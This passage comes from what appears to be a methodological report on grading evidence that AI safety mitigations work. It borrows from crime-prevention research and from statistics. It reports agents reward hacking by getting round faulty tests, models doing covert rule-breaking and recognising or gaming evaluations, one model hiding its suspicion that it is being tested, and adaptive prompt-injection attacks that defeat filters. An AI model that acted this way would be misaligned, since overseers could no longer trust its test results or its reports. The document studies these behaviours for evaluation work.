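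The invented company's claim is about an intermediate outcome, and it will be hard to test as written because a chatbot's operator can't see which users are novices or how much money they have. An evaluator would probably recruit testers, as Clymer and colleagues propose, and measure how many forbidden requests they can get the chatbot to answer. That is a proxy outcome, and the rater would have to decide whether it can support a claim about real users.

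Doctors call a proxy of this kind a surrogate endpoint. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies medicine's rule for surrogate endpoints to AI: a proxy supports a claim about harm only if it predicts that harm in the population concerned. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, found that researchers often treat measures such as refusal rates as if they were real-world outcomes. It also notes that halving a model's score for toxic language does not necessarily halve the harm.

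*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses the term "proxy–target divergence" for cases where a proxy improves while the thing it represents stays the same, gets worse or remains uncertain. Detecting this requires measuring both separately, so a high proxy score is not enough. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests a numerical threshold for studies that use harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones. Before researchers extend their findings to very different tasks, results on the harmless tasks should explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on fairly similar held-out tasks, which is a correlation of about 0.5. This threshold is low, since up to three-quarters of the variation may remain unexplained, but a refusal rate that nobody has compared with anything else does not meet it.

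On the form, a proxy may stand in for harm if earlier studies of similar systems and users measured both and found that improving the proxy reduced the harm. The developer must also not have tuned the mitigation to the test, because a filter trained on the test questions will score well on them even if it fails elsewhere. Some proxies for common harms such as fraud could meet both conditions. Too few biological attacks have been planned with a chatbot's help to check any proxy against them, so the rater should grade the narrower claim about the test score and leave the claim about attacks "unknown".

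Clymer and colleagues offer a way to reason from proxy to harm by modelling safeguards as a delay. Suppose a novice with an unprotected assistant would reach a 10% chance of success after 30 days, and red-teamers find that getting round the safeguards adds 20 days. The novice now needs 50 days to reach the same 10%, and many will have given up by then. The model combines this delay with estimates of how many people try, how long they persist and how much damage a success would do to estimate the expected harm. This is far better than reporting only the 20 days. But several of the inputs are experts' estimates, and Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with very uncertain parameters. It is useful because it opens the step from proxy to harm to criticism, but a study that relies on it should still get the grade "proxy".

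### Harm that moves and protection that spreads

A filter that does everything the company claims may still prevent little harm if the users it blocks go elsewhere, which criminologists call displacement. Offenders may move to another street or hour, change their target or method, or switch to another kind of crime. The reverse is diffusion of benefits, in which protection spreads beyond its target. For example, burglars may avoid the street next to a newly lit estate because they don't know where the new lights end.

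Displacement is less common than most people expect. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures, such as locks and lights, that make crime harder or riskier in a particular setting. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's summary, *The Evidence on Displacement*, the evaluators saw displacement in 26% of 572 checks and diffusion of benefits in 27%. Crime moved to another place in 23% of the 272 checks that looked at place, and to another time in 36% of those that looked at time, though there were only 31 of these. In the 13 studies with enough data to compare the amounts, less crime usually moved nearby than was prevented. *Crime, place, policy, and politics* (Abt, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion from 17 reviews of measures aimed at particular places.

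A very large experiment in Bogotá had different results. The city randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) report in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* that the direct benefits were modest and that crime, especially property crime, appeared to move to neighbouring streets, though violent crime may not have. They suggest that crimes with a lasting motive are easier to displace than crimes of passion.

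Displacement can also mislead an evaluator about the size of an effect. Suppose two neighbouring estates each have 100 burglaries a year, and new lights on one drive 20 of them to the other. The evaluator finds 80 on the lit estate and 120 on the dark one, and reports that burglary is a third lower with lights, although the total hasn't changed. Diffusion has the opposite effect and hides a real benefit. An AI company that filtered half its accounts at random could overstate the filter's effect if blocked users opened new accounts that landed in the unfiltered half.

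The most obvious alternative to a filtered chatbot is a model with downloadable weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machine, without the filters and monitors on the developer's servers. The crime reviews did not study anything like this, so their 26% is not a sound estimate of how many users would switch, but the reviews are more useful for working out which users might. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists three things that make displacement more likely: strong motivation, familiarity with the alternatives and nearby opportunities. A curious user who gets a refusal will probably drop the subject, but someone prepared to spend two weeks on a weapon has a lasting motive and time to learn how to run another model. Distance discourages burglars but hardly matters for a download, so opportunity depends mainly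 on how good the best downloadable model is at the task.

Some protection might spread as well. Users blocked and warned by one company may assume its rivals are watching too, and avoid them. This would resemble the burglars' uncertainty about the lights, but it is equally untested for chatbots.

A claim should therefore state the scope of its outcome. "Fewer novices get weapons advice from this chatbot" and "fewer novices get weapons advice from any AI model" need separate grades. A company can test the first claim on its own system. Testing the second would require finding out what people did after the chatbot refused them, which would be very difficult to do for the users of most concern.

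### What experts and companies claim now

Percentages can make opinion look like evidence of effect. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk. Depending on the risk, 51% to 84% agreed that filtering inputs and outputs would reduce it, and 70% to 91% agreed that reporting safety incidents would. Despite its title, the study measured perceived effectiveness, as Uuk and colleagues state. They also told respondents to assume that the law would require the measures, that companies would carry them out well and that competent regulators would oversee them, which excluded much of what can go wrong with a mitigation. The survey is a reasonable guide to what researchers should test first, but it does not compare protected systems with unprotected ones, so a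 claim that rests on it alone is graded "unknown".

In their safety frameworks, AI companies explain how they will manage severe risks. These documents would be the natural place to state what evidence is enough. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% to 34%. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable thresholds for its safeguards against misuse, and none scored above 25% for showing that those safeguards meet the thresholds. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped write one of the 12 frameworks. They also scored only documents, so a company that tests carefully but has a vague framework would score badly.

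Even one of the better examples leaves important terms undefined. Anthropic's May 2025 framework, which it replaced in February 2026, required that attackers with realistic resources be "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe, relative to other available tools. This specifies attackers, an outcome and a comparison, but two evaluators could read "consistently" and "greatly" differently and disagree about whether the same test results meant the safeguards had passed. Stelling and colleagues give a jailbreak success rate below 1% as an example of a measurable threshold, but a rater would still need to know who was attempting the jailbreaks, how many attempts they had and on which version.

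Stelling and colleagues also found "marginal risk" clauses in the frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI, which let a company judge its safeguards partly by what its competitors do. Under Anthropic's clause, the company might lower its requirements if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. This argument from displacement assumes that most of the people a safeguard stops would get the same help elsewhere. In most of the crime studies, offenders did not simply commit their crimes elsewhere. Attackers with a lasting motive may behave differently, but a company that wants to relax a safeguard on these grounds should write down its claim about them with all six parts and produce the evidence.

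## Rating the design of a study

Once the claim is on the form, the rater identifies what each study compared with what, and uses this to assign the form's first rating, the design level. It is best to do this before looking at the results, because criminologists have found that a study's design partly predicts whether its results are favorable.

### Weaker studies report better results

*Does Research Design Affect Study Outcomes in Criminal Justice?* (Weisburd, Lum and Petrosino, 2001) compares the results of 308 evaluations from the Maryland review. Investigators reported success in 80% of studies at level 1 of the Maryland scale, 74% at level 2, 66% at level 3 and 61% at level 4, but only 37% at level 5, where researchers assign the programme at random. Weaker studies were also less likely to report that a programme did harm.

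These figures cast doubt on the Maryland team's own rule, under which two level 3 studies can be enough for the verdict "works". Two-thirds of level 3 studies report success but little more than a third of randomised trials do, so some programmes probably got that verdict only because no randomised trial had tested them.

Weisburd, Lum and Petrosino attributed the pattern mainly to bias in the weaker designs. At level 4 the remaining threat is selection. A statistician can adjust for offenders' ages and past convictions but seldom for how keen they were to join a programme, which may be why even level 4 studies reported much more favourable results than trials.

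Bias may not explain the whole difference. A trial can change the programme it tests. If staff have to accept people they would normally turn away, for instance, the trial would understate what the programme usually achieves. The levels also cover different programmes. If researchers tended to run trials of counselling and before-and-after studies of locks, and locks work better, the same pattern would appear without any bias. The study counted reported successes whatever their size, and only ten of its evaluations were at level 1. A rater therefore can't use the percentages to work out how much to subtract from a level 2 result.

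*Research Design Influence on Study Outcomes in Crime and Justice* (Welsh, Peel and colleagues, 2011) later dealt with part of this problem by looking at one family of measures, surveillance in public areas. It analysed 136 evaluations and again found that those with weaker designs tended to find better results. The correlation was −0.175, on a scale where −1 would mean that a stronger design always brought a worse result and 0 would mean no link. Welsh and colleagues call this moderate, though it is closer to weak. It was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.029). None of the evaluations was a randomised trial, so the study could not test the drop between levels 4 and 5, which was the largest in the original study.

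### Scared Straight

Scared Straight, a programme of prison visits for teenagers, is the best-known case of a weak study design misleading people. It began in the 1970s at Rahway State Prison in New Jersey, where men serving long sentences gave the visitors frightening accounts of prison life. A 1978 documentary, *Scared Straight!*, reported that 16 of the 17 teenagers it followed were still out of trouble three months later. The film won an Academy Award, and many other states started similar programmes.

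The film's 94% success rate covered only three months and had no comparison group. Most teenagers who had never gone near a prison might also have stayed out of trouble for that long. James Finckenauer, a criminologist at Rutgers University, compared teenagers who visited Rahway with teenagers who did not. In the following six months, 41% of those who visited offended, against 11% of those who did not. Some agencies departed from his random assignment, so his figures alone would not have settled whether the visits worked.

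Other researchers also ran trials, and Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2022) pooled the results in *'Scared Straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency*. They checked whether two doubtful trials were responsible for the finding of harm. The odds of offending were 1.47 times as high among visitors when they left out a trial with inadequate randomisation, and 1.96 times as high when they left out a trial that had lost many participants. Without either trial, the odds were 1.68 times as high, with a plausible range from 1.10 to 2.58. By that last estimate, if 30 in 100 teenagers offend when left alone, about 42 in 100 would offend after a visit. Petrosino and colleagues concluded that such programmes do more harm than doing nothing.

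The evidence still has limits. MMU PERU's *Scared Straight programmes*, a summary from an evaluation unit at Manchester Metropolitan University, dates the last trial to 1983 and notes that nobody knows why the visits increased offending. Follow-up ranged from 3 to 24 months, and the trials measured only how many teenagers offended, not how often. A gentler modern version might do better, but after several trials that point to harm, its supporters should have to run the next one. The 2013 edition of the review found that some agencies were still using the programmes despite the research.

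A company that releases a filter and then counts few harmful answers is in the same position as the makers of the film.

### Five design levels for software

The form adapts the Maryland levels to AI systems. The table applies them to the filter against weapons advice.

| Design level | What the evaluators compare | Example | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The protected system alone, or different models with each other | The filtered chatbot answers 5 of 1,000 forbidden requests | The model might have refused nearly all of them anyway |
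| 2 | The system before and after, or a comparison system that differs in other ways | Harmful answers in the month before the filter and the month after | A new model version, different users, a jailbreak that went out of fashion |
| 3 | The same system with and without the mitigation | Two copies of the chatbot, one with the filter off | Different testers or conditions for the two copies; a quirk of that one model |
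| 4 | Several systems with and without the mitigation, with other differences controlled | Six chatbots, each tested both ways with the same requests and settings | Differences in who tested which version, and when |
| 5 | Random assignment of testers, tasks or traffic | A draw decides which testers attack which version | Faults in carrying out the study; plain bad luck |

Level 3 is easier to reach and more convincing here than on the Maryland scale, at least when a computer sends the requests, because software can be copied exactly. Random assignment matters more when people do the testing. Red-teamers who attack the unfiltered copy first will have learned something by the time they attack the filtered one, and a developer might, without meaning any harm, give the filtered copy to the less experienced team.

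Level 4 guards against a different mistake, treating one model's peculiarities as a general effect. This partly concerns external validity, so the form's levels measure internal validity less purely than the Maryland levels do. The mixture seems worth accepting because companies replace models so often.

### Comparing models

Much of the public evidence about AI safety compares one model with another. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a file system, cheat on ordinary tasks. In this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, the agent exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the job. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that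 Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, and that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Those two companies may have found mitigations that work, but the models also differ in size, in training data and in how their developers taught them to use tools, and the test can't separate these causes. Even two Google models that Gray Swan reported on in the same week of November, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, had rates of 8.0% and 18.6%. The comparison is therefore only level 1 evidence that any particular mitigation reduces cheating.

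The low grade applies only when someone cites the tracker's figures as proof that a certain kind of training works. The tracker measures how models behave, not why they behave that way. A firm choosing an agent for its accounts department wants this comparison because it is buying a whole model rather than a mitigation.

Level 2 comparisons can also mislead in a less obvious way. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. The agents had instructions to report such a problem and not to write code that got around the test. Of the agents working alone, 7% broke this rule, compared with 33% of agents in teams during the first round, before any of them had seen a teammate's work.

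The teams' instructions also contained an extra sentence, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, so the first comparison could not show whether teamwork or the sentence caused the difference in cheating. Vaid therefore tested the two separately. When single agents received the sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When team members did not receive it and had nothing from their teammates to look at, only 4 of 68 cheated. The sentence had caused the difference, but anyone who stopped at the first comparison would have attributed it to teamwork.

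*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, July 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, comes close to an exemplary level 4 design. It tested whether instructions could stop models from cheating on cybersecurity exercises. Each of 22 models attempted 23 tasks under three sets of instructions: one that didn't mention cheating, one that simply asked the model not to cheat, and a stern one that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened failure. Kouremetis audited all 1,518 runs individually.

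Cheating fell from 33.0% of runs to 8.5% under the sternest instructions. The report emphasizes the models that cheated anyway, but a sentence or two that removes about three-quarters of the cheating is an easy and fairly effective mitigation. A criminologist would worry more about two other findings. In four models the warning seems to have increased cheating, as the prison visits did with teenagers. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the systems that ran the test, which looks like displacement. With only one run for each combination of model, task and instructions, the increases in the four models could be chance. But an average over all 22 models would have hidden them, and a study of one model could have missed them or found only an increase.

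### Random assignment of agents

Vaid's main experiments are an example of level 5, with one reservation. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents and mainly tested whether cheating spreads from one agent to another. When agents could see that a teammate's cheat had passed as acceptable work, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some of the experiments tested remedies. In one, an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat that named the faulty test and the rule. The warning reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. But when the record already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the warning. Rejecting cheats also worked less well than a rater would conclude from the reviewer's detection rate alone. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of those cheats in the record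 also cheated.

Several design features make these results convincing. Most experiments changed one thing at a time and used the same problems in every condition. Before each experiment, Vaid wrote down the sample size, the main outcome and the planned analysis. This practice, called preregistration, makes it harder to run twenty comparisons and report only the best one. The graders that decided whether a submission was a cheat were not told which condition it came from, though they were language models, not people.

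The reservation about this rating is that Vaid decided which condition each agent entered, and the paper never mentions random assignment. With people that would be a serious flaw, because the experimenter might put the promising cases in one group. But the agents within a comparison were fresh copies of the same model, so Vaid's choice was nearly as good as random assignment. Another rater might still prefer level 4 until Vaid releases the protocols and code, as promised, at publication, so it is useful that the form requires raters to write down a reason for each rating.

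A level 5 rating does not mean the results generalize. The first 14 experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model Vaid tested, never cheated. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The results are strong evidence that a warning reduces cheating among copies of the OpenAI model on similar tasks, but not that warnings make agent teams honest in general.

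### Random assignment of people

AI agents are cheap to run, follow instructions and are available at any hour, whereas many claims about misuse concern people. Trials with people are slower and more expensive, but one trial has shown that they are possible even for biological risks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 volunteers with little or no laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, they spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps in producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading AI models of the time.

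An independent statistician assigned the volunteers to groups using random numbers from a public source. Two couriers collected the volunteers' samples and shuffled them so that assessors couldn't tell which group had produced each one. Four of the 77 volunteers with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

The trial was well run by the What Works Centre's three conditions for execution. The groups were well balanced at the start. Thirteen volunteers with AI and 12 without it left early or missed too many sessions, so the losses were almost equal. Four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

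The trial also shows why dropouts matter. In the cell-growing task, 69% of all volunteers with AI succeeded, against 55% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among volunteers who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant. The second comparison shows a larger benefit from AI but is less trustworthy, because volunteers were assigned AI at random but chose whether to keep attending, and those who dropped out may have differed between the two groups. Raters should normally use the result for everyone who was randomly assigned.

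Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting success rates of 19% and 40%, but so few people finished in either group that it could easily have missed a real benefit to novices from using AI. The main result therefore doesn't prove that AI gives them no help, and volunteers with AI did get further through most of the steps. The models are also well over a year old, which is a long time in this field.

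It matters more for the form that the trial did not test a mitigation. The researchers switched off the models' safety classifiers, a kind of filter, so the comparison measures the uplift from an AI model. To learn what a filter prevents, a team would need a third group with the filters on. That is an obvious next trial, but it would probably have to be much larger, since a filter can only reduce uplift if there is some to begin with.

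### Test pressure

A study can have an excellent design and still test the mitigation much too gently. Suppose a manufacturer fits a new lock to 500 front doors, chosen at random from 1,000, and its testers turn each handle once and try nothing else. The comparison is level 5 and the new locks will do very well, even though a burglar would go on to try the windows.

The form's second rating, test pressure, records how hard the testers tried to defeat the mitigation. In a "fixed" test, evaluators choose their attempts in advance. In an "adaptive" test, they adjust their attempts to the mitigation and keep trying after a failure. In a "field" test, real users and attackers encounter the mitigation in actual use. Criminologists could manage without such a rating because measures like street lighting are tested on real offenders from the start, but AI developers do most of their testing before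 release.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the difference matters by testing ten defences against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material, such as an email, that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The study first used a standard set of attacks written in advance, then had another AI model revise them over six rounds, telling that model only whether each attempt had succeeded. The table shows the attack success rate (the share of attempts that produced the harmful behaviour) for four of the defences, all on the same small OpenAI model.

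| Defence | Fixed test | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (filter) | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT (limits on what the agent may do) | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard is the best of the three filters on the fixed test, with a perfect score. Against adaptive attacks, however, ProtectAI lets through about half as many attacks as PIGuard. The fixed test therefore exaggerates how well the filters work, and a customer who used it to choose a filter would have picked the wrong one.

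The adaptive figures are less damning when compared with the 52.4% success rate of adaptive attacks against no defence. PIGuard stopped nearly half of the attacks that would have worked, and ProtectAI stopped about 70%. A headline such as "filter fails 28% of the time" omits this comparison, which the design level is meant to ensure, while "filter blocks everything" omits the adaptive attacks. The study tested ten defences and five target models both ways, so it rates level 4 and adaptive.

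Users also differ in how much their requests expose them to attack. Adaptive attacks on agents protected by PIGuard succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user spelled out the whole task and 54.2% of the time when the user let the agent decide what to do based on what it found, as in "do everything on my to-do list". How fully the user specifies the task is an important moderator, because delegating a to-do list is much of the reason for having an agent.

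Some defences held up. CaMeL and ROPE track where information comes from and don't depend on recognising suspicious text, so rewording the text gains an attacker little. Several of the same researchers also created ROPE.

The gap appears in other studies, but its size is hard to measure. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on seven defences. Over two models, the most successful adaptive attack on each defence had a success rate an average of 15.8 percentage points higher than the most successful fixed attack. But the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, from what the paper calls a "vulnerable subset", because adaptive attacks take far more resources to run. Some of the difference may come from the choice of cases, so this is a level 2 comparison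 for measuring what adaptation adds.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported that adaptive attacks overcame 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

The effort behind an adaptive test can range from six rounds of automatic revision to months of work by specialists. In a few of the tests by Ma and colleagues, the adaptive attacks even did worse than the fixed ones, mostly against defences that were already weak. The rater should therefore write down who the testers were, how many attempts they had and what they knew about the mitigation. A filter that survives a weekend of attacks by two interns has passed an adaptive test, but that is little evidence that it would withstand a determined group.

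Intense testing does not make up for a poor comparison. Gray Swan runs public contests with prizes for people who can get AI models to misbehave. In the one that ended on 27 November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts. About 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, and 26% of the contestants succeeded at least once. Few developers could test a model that heavily, and the contest is a good way to find weaknesses. But it compares different models with each other, so it rates level 1, adaptive, as evidence for a particular mitigation. The test by Kouremetis rates level 4, fixed. Averaging the two ratings would hide the fact that the contest needs a better comparison and the Kouremetis test needs tougher testers.

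Field evidence has the most realistic pressure but usually the worst design, because a company can hardly leave a random half of its users without protection against a severe risk. For milder harms, such as spam or insults, companies can quite practically assign real traffic at random, and such a study could earn the top rating for both design and realism. For severe risks, most studies will offer either a good comparison under artificial pressure or a poor comparison under real pressure, and a rater should want some of each.

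### When there is little to prevent

Ma and colleagues also ran their fixed attacks against Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, with no added defence. The attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time, so any filter placed in front of that model will have an attack success rate close to zero, even a filter that does nothing. Statisticians call this a floor effect, where the outcome is already so low that a mitigation has almost no room to reduce it.

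A floor effect can make a mitigation look effective or useless, depending on how a company presents the result. Suppose only 3 in 1,000 attacks succeed against the unprotected model. The company could truthfully say that fewer than 1 attack in 100 succeeds with its filter, or that the filter prevents at most 3 attacks in 1,000. The test can't show whether the filter works, because attacks rarely succeed even without it. Detecting the floor effect requires testing the unprotected model, so a level 1 study, which tests only the protected system, would not reveal it.

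Vaid's experiments had the same difficulty. In networks of 256 agents, warnings from honest members kept cheating down to 12% on the first problem, compared with 30% when the honest members stayed silent. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule with or without warnings, so the results don't show whether warnings would have helped there. The same is true of the results for the Claude agents, which did not cheat.

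If a model scores near zero for harm even without the mitigation, evaluators can make the test harder by using adaptive attacks or more difficult tasks. They can also try the mitigation on a model that fails more often, although a filter that protects a weak model may add little to a strong one. If the score without the mitigation stays near zero after serious efforts to raise it, the system may not need the mitigation for this particular harm, and a company might save some money by leaving it out.

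### Models that recognise a test

AI models, like people, sometimes change their behaviour when researchers watch them, and they can pick up signs that a situation is artificial. This can spoil an otherwise very good comparison.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Bronson Schoen, Evgenia Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained two OpenAI models to avoid covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information from the user. The training taught the models written principles against deception and had them reason about those principles before acting. The researchers then put the trained and untrained versions through the same tests, which differed from the training material. For the larger model, o3, the rate of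 covert behaviour fell from 13% to 0.4%.

Schoen and colleagues ran the same tests on the same model with and without the training, and covert behaviour fell by about 97%. On the form, this is at least a sound level 3 study. But as a side effect, the trained models remarked more often in their written reasoning that they were probably in a test. To find out whether that mattered, the researchers altered the reasoning to include or exclude such remarks. Covert behaviour was rarer when the model believed it was being tested and more common when it did not. The researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from better recognition of tests.

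Suppose a restaurant chain trains its kitchen staff in hygiene, and inspectors then find 97% fewer violations. The staff may be washing their hands more, but they may also have learned from the training to recognise inspectors and behave better when one is present. Comparing trained and untrained kitchens can't distinguish these explanations, even with many kitchens chosen at random, because the training would be the cause in both cases. To tell which is right, the chain would need inspectors whom the staff don't recognise.

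Reading a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test may be a temporary solution. The trade news site Forkast reports that a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, has learned not to reveal such suspicions. Forkast also describes a test by Apollo in which the model tried to game the evaluation but, in about 70% of the samples, was completely wrong about what the evaluators were measuring. Recognizing a test can therefore distort results in either direction, because a model that misjudges the test's purpose might hide an ability that nobody was worried about, or misbehave in the way the evaluators were looking for.

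Test recognition is a much bigger problem for mitigations that change the model's own behaviour, as training does, than for a simple word filter, which treats tests and real requests alike. For mitigations that change the model's behaviour, the rater should note whether the evaluators looked for signs of recognition, whether they tried to make the test indistinguishable from ordinary work, and whether anyone has compared the results with behaviour in real use. Without that comparison, a 97% reduction supports a claim about behaviour in tests, but the claim about real use stays "unknown", whatever the design level.

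## Working out how much a clean result shows

Evaluators get a clean result when they test a system and observe no harmful behaviour. A developer can truthfully report "no harmful answers observed" after ten requests or ten million, so the phrase means little by itself. How much a clean result shows depends mainly on the number of tests and on how often harm would have appeared if the mitigation had failed.

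### The rule of three

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1 request in 100. It has only about a 5% chance of answering 300 requests in a row safely. An evaluator who sees 300 safe answers can therefore be fairly confident that the harm rate is below 1%, because a higher rate would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. In general, after n independent trials without harm, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

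Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who have not yet had an adverse event with a procedure. A surgeon whose first 50 patients all survived an operation can rule out a death rate much above 6%, but not one of 5%.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model answers all of them safely, its harm rate is probably below 0.57%. With 100,000 clean prompts, the limit falls to 0.003%. A chatbot that receives a million such requests a year could give up to 5,700 harmful answers under the first limit and up to 30 under the second.

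These limits are deliberately pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using them to compare interventions. Suppose one filter has no failures on 100 test prompts and another has none on 3,000. Their limits are 3% and 0.1%, but this difference comes entirely from the number of prompts tested, so it doesn't show that the second filter is better.

### The likelihood ratio

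A rater also wants to know whether a clean result favours the claim that the mitigation works. That depends on how likely the result would be in each case. Let p1 be the harm rate if the mitigation failed and p0 the rate if it worked. Each answer then has a probability of 1 − p1 or 1 − p0 of being harmless. For n independent answers, the evaluator multiplies that probability by itself n times. Dividing one result by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

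> [(1 − p1) / (1 − p0)]^n

A ratio of 1 means the clean result is no evidence either way. A ratio of 0.5 halves the odds that the mitigation failed.

Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs works through this formula in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose the harm rate is 0.1% if a mitigation failed and 0.05% if it worked. The chance of 520 clean answers is then 59% if it failed and 77% if it worked, a ratio of 0.77. A rater who began with even odds would still put the chance that the mitigation had failed at 44%. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, however, only 138 clean answers are needed for a ratio of 0.5, because the chance of getting them is 25% if the mitigation failed and 50% if it worked.

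The table gives the number of clean prompts needed to reduce the odds of failure by a factor of 2, 10 or 100, if a working mitigation halves the harm rate.

| Harm rate if the mitigation failed | Factor of 2 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The factor a regulator needs depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts with even odds that a model is safe, and thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, needs a factor of 100. The rarest harms are often the worst, and a harm that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many prompts to reach the same factor.

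Whether a single harmful answer counts for or against a mitigation depends on the harm rate. At a rate of 1%, a failed mitigation should let through about five harmful answers in 520 prompts, so seeing only one is evidence that the mitigation worked. At 0.1%, one harmful answer is evidence that it failed, and that evidence is stronger than the evidence of success a clean result would have given.

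The ratio's accuracy depends on the two rates in the formula. For a claim that a filter halves harmful answers, p1 is the rate of harmful answers with the filter off. The chatbot in the report's first example answered 40 of 1,000 forbidden requests without its filter, or 4%. If it then handled 100 similar requests safely with the filter on, the ratio would be about 0.13, which is good evidence from a small test. If it had answered only 3 in 1,000 without the filter, the same 100 clean answers would give a ratio of 0.86. A level 1 study never measures the unprotected system, so the rater can only estimate the ratio by guessing p1.

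### Eight test suites

Kaur applied this arithmetic to eight published test suites with between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven have at least 299, enough that a model with a 1% harm rate would get a clean result less than 5% of the time. For a harm rate of 0.1%, the same standard requires 2,995 prompts, more than any of the suites has. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would get a clean result on AdvBench 59% of the time. At 0.001%, an evaluator would need about 140 times as many prompts as the largest suite has.

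Comparing two models takes more prompts than showing that one model's harm rate is low. An evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench, the chance is only 23%.

Kaur concludes that safety benchmarks are useful for common harms and far too small for rare ones. That seems right, but the audit assumes the harm rates, and it covers the size of the suites, not their quality. Two of the suites don't measure harmful answers. The smallest counts harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses, and the largest is a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety.

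### Why a skilled test can replace thousands of prompts

The same formula works for a team of red-teamers who adapt their attacks. p1 is the chance that they break a system whose mitigation has failed, and p0 is the chance if the mitigation works. Suppose these are 90% and 10%. If the team doesn't break the system, the likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.90, so one unsuccessful campaign cuts the odds that the mitigation has failed by a factor of nine. With harm rates of 0.1% for a failed mitigation and 0.05% for a working one, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean prompts.

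A team with a high attack success rate can still provide little evidence when it fails. Suppose another team breaks 90% of unsafe systems but also 85% of safe ones. If it fails five times in a row, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of less than eight, so its five failures provide less evidence than one failure by the first team. A team that breaks safe and unsafe systems equally often provides no evidence when it fails. An attack success rate measured on one kind of system can't distinguish these teams, because it doesn't show how often they would break the other kind.

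These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. Measuring p1 requires a positive control, a system that evaluators know to be unsafe. *AuditBench* (2026) supplies models with implanted hidden behaviours for this purpose. The models must not reveal those behaviours when asked directly, because otherwise any team would look skilled. In an earlier exercise of this kind, three of four teams found the hidden objective. With so few teams, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 99%. If teams never raise false alarms, a clean report from another team would reduce the odds of a hidden objective to a quarter of what they were if the detection rate is the observed 75%, but only to about four-fifths if it is 19%.

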